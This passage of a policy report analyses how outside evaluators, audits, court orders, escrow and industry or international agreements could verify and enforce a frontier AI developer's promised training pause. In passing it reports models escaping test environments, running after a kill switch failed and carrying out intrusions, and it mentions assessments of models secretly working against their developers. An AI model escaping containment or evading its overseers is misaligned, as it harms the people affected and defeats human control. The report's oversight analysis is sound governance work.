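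A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, had stricter publication terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

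### Altman's pledge and the November agreements

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to its employees', and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an October Reuters report that, while negotiating the terms, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

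Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except on a few subjects.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms, which are much narrower than Anthropic's and differ from one assessor to another. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through its training.)

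| Assessor | Scope | Team and length | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no end date reported | Company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories; METR can publicly dispute them |
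| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still to be agreed | Not reported | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Not reported |
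| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results, safety-case documents and approved researchers | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, to monitor and correct training runs | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings |

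Critics say that OpenAI's agreements don't give assessors employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage anyone from quietly reporting a broken promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in the autumn agreed that the company was retreating from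 Altman's pledge.

The most important criticism for enforcing a pause comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who notes in thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. METR will see a lot of data from one large training run, but if OpenAI secretly continued a different run during a pause, METR's agreement would give it no right to inspect that run. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately and should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

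OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. It told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks that claim is plausible, but it worried him that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

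OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and it has good reason to worry about protecting its secrets. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic had agreed to much broader access a month earlier, despite having the same worries and no more standards to work from. OpenAI's agreements are useful research collaborations, but they do not yet fulfil Altman's pledge.

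They do improve on the pledge in one respect, because they name organisations that have accepted specific terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it could be unfavourable. If OpenAI broke that term, Apollo might have a contract claim. More realistically, Apollo could say in its report that OpenAI had refused to provide the evidence.

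Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the next level up can publish without permission, but only METR has employee-like access. It is still unclear how useful that access will be, because six people cannot follow everything that happens in a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team could spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

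### Incidents that companies report themselves

Assessors with narrow access will miss a lot, so the public also depends on companies to report their own incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing them. The framework is voluntary, so what OpenAI has reported since then matters more than the framework's wording.

The record is mixed. OpenAI reported the escape of 20 September within about a week, much faster than it told Australia about the Medicare breach. But if California's figures are right, by November the public knew of only a third of the losses of control that OpenAI had reported to investigators. Some of the others may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have had to give the affected organisations time to fix a weakness before announcing it. An outsider who had seen all the reports could judge whether those reasons explain the gap.

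There is no reliable count of how often victims find these intrusions before the developer does, because intrusions that everyone missed can't be counted. The developer found the intrusion first in at least three of five well-documented cases, which were the Medicare breach and two of the three intrusions by Anthropic's models. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

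Complaints from victims are a poor substitute for inspecting developers' logs, because the developer may be the only party able to discover an accident.

### Audits required by law

Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill passed.

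An annual audit has two weaknesses as a check on a pause. First, OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and an auditor who arrived the following year could only reconstruct it from records. Second, an audit against the company's safety framework would miss a pause promised only in an essay. But a compulsory audit has one big advantage over the November agreements, because the company can't opt out of it.

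California has started with the auditors instead. SB 813 creates a state framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. A registry would help an attorney general or a business customer identify auditors and make it easier to notice one with a bad record, but it doesn't by itself require OpenAI to hire an auditor.

Lawmakers will also have to decide how thorough an audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from the AI auditing institute AVERI, defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Most of OpenAI's arrangements look closer to the lowest level. Confirming a pause that a company had a strong motive to break would need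 an audit at or near the highest level.

### What financial auditing suggests about independence

Every company listed on an American stock exchange must already let outsiders check its accounts, and lawmakers have had decades to learn how those checks fail. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for Enron. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and by creating a regulator to inspect audit firms.

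Companies pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't rule out a credible audit. METR nevertheless refuses payment from the developers it assesses, according to its *Featured Research*. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months in 2026, so it can afford to. But it accepts free use of the developers' models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Goodfire's independence is easier to question. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but thezvi describes its assessment as looking a lot like contract work, and its main job at OpenAI is to help the company's researchers improve their models.

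Who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. A listed company's auditor answers to a committee of independent directors, not to the managers who prepared the accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own assessors and can decline to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues write that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

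An experiment in India suggests that auditors can become much more truthful when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring pollution is much simpler than judging whether a model is safe, but assessors hired by AI developers have the same basic conflict of interest.

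Random assignment would be harder in AI because so few organisations can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a government-run assessor as another option. It argues that this could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. But a government that wants faster AI development may not look hard for reasons to slow it down.

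Assessors chosen by a developer can still be critical. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did "not adequately" support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

Publication rules in AI have some precedent in financial auditing. A financial auditor publishes a short opinion and keeps the detailed evidence confidential, so an audit can be useful even with some redaction. But the company cannot hide an unfavourable opinion and still meet its legal duty to file audited accounts. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this, because METR can publish its conclusions and say whether it thought a redaction was justified. Transluce's terms are much weaker, because it can't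 tell the public what it found about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the July attack came mostly from such a model.

Auditors also fail when they trust the client's documents. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for more than three years, EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to hold there. An assessor would make the same mistake by accepting a developer's own log of a pause without asking the cloud supplier.

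No assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI can order a training run to stop. A financial auditor can't shut a company down either, but if the company fails to deal with a significant illegal act the auditor has found, American law requires the auditor to report to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. The November agreements are not known to contain a similar duty to alert a regulator.

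Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner's agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and METR can only publish. In June, OpenAI proposed that the federal government be required to evaluate the most capable models before their release, but that regulators not decide whether a company may release them (CSO Online, 2026). Under that proposal, a government evaluator could find that a promised safeguard was missing and still have no power to delay the release.

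## Ways to make a promised pause binding

An outsider who finds that a developer has broken a pause also needs a way to make it stop. A pause that someone else can enforce has five parts:

- A trigger, meaning the event that starts the pause, such as a model leaving its test environment.
- A defined scope, which lists the models, computers and activities that must stop.
- A verifier, someone outside the company with a right to see the records.
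- A sanction for restarting too soon.
- A condition for restarting that somebody other than the developer confirms.

OpenAI's September pause had no outside verifier, no sanction and no condition for restarting that anyone else had to confirm.

### How large the sanction has to be

A developer that cares only about money will keep a pause if it expects to lose by breaking it:

p × S > G

G is what the developer gains by breaking the pause, S is the sanction, and p is the probability that someone catches the breach and imposes the sanction.

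Suppose OpenAI's next model would add 10% to its reported revenue of $70 billion a year, and secretly breaking a 14-day pause would let the company release it 14 days sooner. The gain is $7 billion × 14/365, or about $270 million. If p is one half, S must exceed about $540 million. That value of p may be too high, since even a 70% chance that an outsider notices the breach and a 70% chance that a court then imposes the sanction give a p of only 0.49.

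American penalties reach $540 million only if a court counts a great many violations:

| Penalty | Maximum | What it would take to exceed $540 million |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than 540 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 181 violations |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | More than 108,000 violations by two defendants |
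| Breach of an FTC order | Just over $50,000 per violation | More than 10,000 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Turnover above $18 billion |

If a judge treated each day of a 14-day breach as a separate violation of SB 53, OpenAI could owe at most $14 million. The EU's fine is large enough, but EU rules mostly don't cover models that a company never puts on the market.

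The $270 million figure is only an illustration. It is revenue rather than profit, which makes it too high, but it leaves out the value of staying ahead of a rival, which could be much larger. Lost customers and staff would add to the sanction if the breach became public.

The fine can be smaller if the company also loses what it gained. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled with the FTC and agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. If a developer trained a model during a pause and had to delete it before earning anything from it, the deletion would account for $270 million of the $540 million, and the fine would only have to cover the rest.

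A promise in a speech carries none of these sanctions. Six instruments could attach one, and they differ a lot in speed (the times are rough estimates):

| Instrument | Who can start it | Time until it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary injunction | An attorney general or an injured party | Days in an emergency, often months |
| Consent decree | A government that has sued, with the company's agreement | Weeks once they agree on terms |
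| Licence to train | A legislature | A year or more |
| Bond or escrow | The company and one other party | Weeks |
| Conditional agreement among developers | The developers | Months, or longer if they need antitrust clearance |
| International agreement | Governments | Usually years |

### Florida's request for an injunction

On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a state judge in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and approval. The motion is part of the lawsuit over ChatGPT that the state filed in June. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors, marketing it as safe, and letting it speak in the first person.

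A temporary injunction lasts until the court decides the case. Courts normally grant one only if the claimant will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and if the injunction would serve the public interest. Florida argues that it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, because its consumer law expressly allows injunctions. Florida courts have accepted similar arguments from local governments enforcing their own laws, so the state may well be right.

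The bigger problem is that halting the development of new models goes much further than the legal claim requires. Florida's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT, and a judge could stop that by restricting its advertising. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and an attack on RubyGems, a service for software developers, to justify the halt. These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI's tests were dangerous, but they have less to do with what it told ChatGPT's customers. The requests about marketing and children therefore have a better chance than the one about development.

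The wording is another weakness. Disobeying an injunction is contempt, so the injunction must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. "Independent guardrails" leaves open who must be independent, what they must check and what counts as a new model. OpenAI could also argue that a county judge in Florida should not control training in other states.

The motion quotes Altman, who told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the state's reply that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Publicly asking for a limit isn't legal consent to one, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that such a limit would be unreasonable.

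OpenAI responded to Florida's motion by saying it had already paused training its most capable models, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The company restarted training three days after Florida filed the motion.

The two sides had already spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint mentions a federal law on children's privacy, and on 10 July Florida asked the judge to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Judge Cannon had done so by mid-September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). That is the latest public ruling. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the injunction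 request but no decision on it, and the latest reports don't mention one either.

### A consent decree

Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, invited Altman to join the request. If OpenAI accepted, the two sides could agree on a narrower order and ask the judge to enter it as a consent decree. Florida would not have to prove its case, and OpenAI would avoid a trial and the release of its internal documents.

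A decree can include terms that a judge might hesitate to impose on an unwilling company, such as a named verifier and a fixed payment for each day of breach. American environmental decrees often include daily payments. A decree is also hard to escape. Under *Rufo v Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a party that wants a federal court to change a decree must generally show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. A competitor's new model might count as such a change, but the company would have to persuade a judge, whereas it could revise a promise on its website without anyone's approval.

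California's November lawsuit is a better basis for a decree than Florida's because it already concerns how OpenAI tests unreleased models. A pause after each escape would be a natural remedy for the harm California alleges.

Decrees depend on the government to negotiate and enforce them. An attorney general who wants a quick victory may accept weak terms, and a successor may not enforce them. In May 2025 the US Justice Department abandoned proposed decrees that the previous administration had negotiated with the police in Louisville and Minneapolis. Members of the public usually cannot enforce a decree themselves.

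### Permission before training

A licensing requirement would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show that a training run was acceptably safe before starting it. An unlicensed run would be illegal whatever the company had promised. A regulator could grant the licence by approving a safety case, and suspend it if a model escaped.

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days. It can then begin unless the agency has put the trial on hold. A similar 30-day rule for the largest training runs would prevent a slow regulator from blocking them by doing nothing.

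No current American proposal goes this far. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would give developers a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

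Anthropic has since shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would have to involve more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds much like those in SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The bill would therefore probably not have stopped any training in 2026, even after the Hugging Face attack.

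The draft bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. This matters because the government has already acted faster by other means. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from political pressure, but the government should not have to show an imminent catastrophe before asking for a suspension.

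Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate to require companies that want to operate there to maintain security controls at every stage of development, undergo independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet set the thresholds, penalties or starting date.

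Licensing fails when the regulator relies too heavily on the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

### Money the developer loses automatically

A developer could make its promise expensive to break without waiting for a new law. It would sign a contract with another party, such as a state or a large customer, and place money in escrow, where a bank holds it under agreed instructions. The bank would pay the money out if the verifier certified a breach, and return it to the developer if the pause ended properly.

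This improves both parts of the deterrence condition, because the parties can set S as high as they like and p no longer depends on winning a long lawsuit. The deposit also costs an honest developer little. If the money could have earned 5 percentage points more a year elsewhere, tying up $600 million for 14 days would cost about $1.2 million. A company's refusal to risk the deposit would be some evidence that it doubted it would keep its promise.

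American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment set to punish a breach rather than to estimate the loss from it. A customer that lost $1 million because of a secret restart would struggle to keep a $600 million payment. The developer could reduce this risk by making the promise to a government, whose interest in public safety is harder to value in money, or by including the payment in a consent decree.

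A legislature could remove most of the doubt by requiring developers to post a bond before a large training run. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post one before opening a surface mine, and they forfeit it if they don't restore the land. However, a developer might treat the bond as a fee and choose to forfeit $600 million if winning a race were worth $5 billion.

### An agreement that starts when enough developers join

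Developers often say they cannot pause because their rivals won't. To address this, each company can sign a conditional agreement to pause that takes effect only once a certain number of named competitors have also signed.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used such a rule. It took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Because the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which gave Russia a lot of bargaining power. An AI agreement that required every large developer to join would give the same power to the most reluctant one. If it required only three, the others could keep developing while those three paused.

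The most detailed design for AI is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

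Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a plan for developers to pause after a model fails a test. The weakest relies on public pressure, the second on an agreement between developers, the third on an auditor they share, and the strongest on a legal requirement. The shared auditor is useful because companies would not need to show each other their test results. But the plan would need another trigger for an accident like the Hugging Face attack, in which the testing itself caused the harm.

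A signed agreement would also solve the problem of standing. Each signatory would make its promise in exchange for the others', so any of them could sue one that restarted early. But courts won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

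Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. Under antitrust law, a promise to slow down together looks much worse than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The law firm cites *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

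Developers can reasonably reply that a pause after an accident is temporary and that they would still compete on price and on every model already for sale, whereas the engineers wanted to stop price competition permanently. A court might apply the rule of reason to a narrow agreement about testing. But directors would still be taking a large risk, because injured customers can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, the companies would owe $180 million.

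Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

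The subscribers have to prove that the companies had an agreement, and similar public statements are not enough by themselves. But an antitrust claim doesn't require a formal contract, so the companies could in theory be liable for an understanding that none of them could have enforced against the others. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceX's AI business from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of the latest reports, there was no public decision on whether the companies broke the law.

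Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times (2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Koenig (2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*) reported that by October, companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

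Antitrust officials were skeptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC head Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

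Companies can ask his department to review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. That would help with a narrow agreement to share information about escapes. But a favourable answer wouldn't bind private claimants such as the four subscribers, and neither would new guidelines. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

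Companies and governments can reduce the antitrust risk without a new exemption. The companies can jointly ask a legislature to require a pause, because antitrust law allows joint lobbying. A state can also sign a separate decree with each developer, so that each owes its duty to the state and not to its rivals. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the federal government sponsors and supervises. Officials used the Act in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. The Act might not cover a slowdown, though, and this administration would have to want one.

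If Congress does write an exemption, it should cover only a published agreement with a specific trigger, government supervision and an expiry date. Europe would still apply its own rules. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks discussions of common safety standards may be lawful there if they don't make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

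Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could take over part of this work. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety authority. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and approve auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which could include a promise to pause. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, and they did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

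The companies first wanted a body they would run with the government. The White House drafted an order to create one, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel a firm. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to be a member. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

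Membership in the planned authority would be voluntary, and no government agency would supervise it. A developer could therefore resign whenever it wanted to avoid a pause. The founders would also be writing rules for their competitors without official oversight, the arrangement that most worries antitrust lawyers. For now, the authority is better suited to defining a breach than to punishing one, but it could become a useful enforcer if Congress later required large developers to join and put an agency in charge.

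### An agreement between governments

Only governments can bind developers in several countries at once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how they might do it. It took effect in January 1989, after at least 11 countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

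A treaty on AI training could combine a similar threshold with limits on selling advanced chips to countries that didn't join. But companies were developing substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas nobody has an equally good substitute for a more capable model. Countries also value these models for military use, and any member could eventually withdraw. Amodei put global coordination last among his three steps and accepted that it would be the hardest, since it would need inspections that rival governments trusted.

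Talks may also start badly if one side writes the terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which described Amodei's plan as a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. His essay had discussed widening the American lead over China.

### Four objections

Foreign rivals could continue while American developers wait, which matters most if the pause is long. If the leading American company were six months ahead, a 14-day pause would use up about 8% of its lead, which seems worthwhile to fix a test environment that models can escape. A one-year pause would use up all of it. Better security also protects the lead, because a rival that steals a model doesn't need to catch up on its own. An agreement could let the developer ask to end a pause early if a foreign competitor came close to catching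 up, as long as a judge or regulator, not the developer, decided whether that had happened.

Critics also argue that a pause is too hard to define, because a company could rename a training run, split it into smaller ones or improve a model by other means. This is a good reason not to promise a pause in "AI development". It is less persuasive against a rule that lists particular models and forbids anyone to change their weights, train copies of them or run them with tools. Such a rule would also stop some harmless work, but for a pause of a few weeks that is better than a rule with gaps.

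Regulators have fewer experts than the companies they would supervise. Even some people planning the Standards Authority doubt that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the resources to test the most advanced models. But a regulator doesn't need to understand everything about a model to know that it left its sandbox or that a paused run restarted. It would need more expertise to judge whether the new safeguards work. The government could hire outside assessors for that and charge developers, as the Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992.

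The objection that rules help incumbents has the most support among officials. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies raised it against Amodei's proposed antitrust waiver. It is convincing when large companies set the standards that newcomers must meet, but a pause that binds only the leading companies gives others time to catch up. Anthropic's draft framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its research spending exceeded $1 billion. A pause with a similar limit would exempt most startups.

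### A model clause

A binding pause could be quite short. Suppose that California and a developer asked a judge to enter these terms as part of a consent decree:

> 1. If a model reaches any computer or online service outside the Developer's test environment without written permission, the Developer must, within one hour of learning of it, stop training that model and all models built from it, and stop running them with tools.
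> 2. Within 24 hours, the Developer must give the Verifier named in this decree a list of everything it has stopped, and access to its computing logs and cloud bills until the pause ends.
> 3. The pause ends when the Verifier certifies that it retried the model's escape route and spent seven days trying others, and that none worked. If the Verifier has not decided within 30 days, the Developer may ask the Court to decide.
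> 4. For each day of breach, the Developer must pay the State $50 million, drawn first from the $700 million it has placed in escrow. It must also delete any weights it trained in breach.
> 5. Only the Court may change these terms or end them early.

The clause has an answer to each of the five questions that decide whether a promise is enforceable:

| Question | Answer in the clause | Remaining weakness |
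|---|---|---|
| Is it definite? | It sets the event, the activities and the deadlines | The parties could dispute what counts as a model "built from" another |
| Can an outsider see a breach? | The Verifier reads the logs and the bills | The developer might hide the escape itself |
| Who has standing? | California, as a party to the decree | A future attorney general might not act |
| What sanction follows? | Daily payments, deletion and contempt of court | A developer in a very close race might still pay |
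| Can the developer withdraw? | Only with the Court's permission | The Court could agree too easily |

Under the earlier assumptions, the developer gains about $19 million for each day it breaks the pause. With a 50% chance of having to pay $50 million, its expected payment is $25 million, not counting the loss from deleting anything.

Under the clause, the pause would have started automatically in September, because the model that escaped on the 20th reached a public chatbot. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the model kept running for more than two hours after the kill switch failed, so OpenAI might have missed the one-hour deadline, depending on when staff learned of the escape. The company could not have restarted on 1 October based only on its own confidence. METR and Redwood Research had not verified its fixes when they reported on 22 October. If OpenAI had restarted without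 a certificate, it would have owed $1.05 billion by then.

The one-hour limit starts only when the developer learns of the escape, and a company that doesn't look may not learn of it for weeks. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach. Starting the hour at the escape would punish a developer for failing to stop something it could not yet see. A better solution is to let the Verifier search the logs all year, not only during a pause, and to start the hour as soon as either the Verifier or the developer finds the escape.
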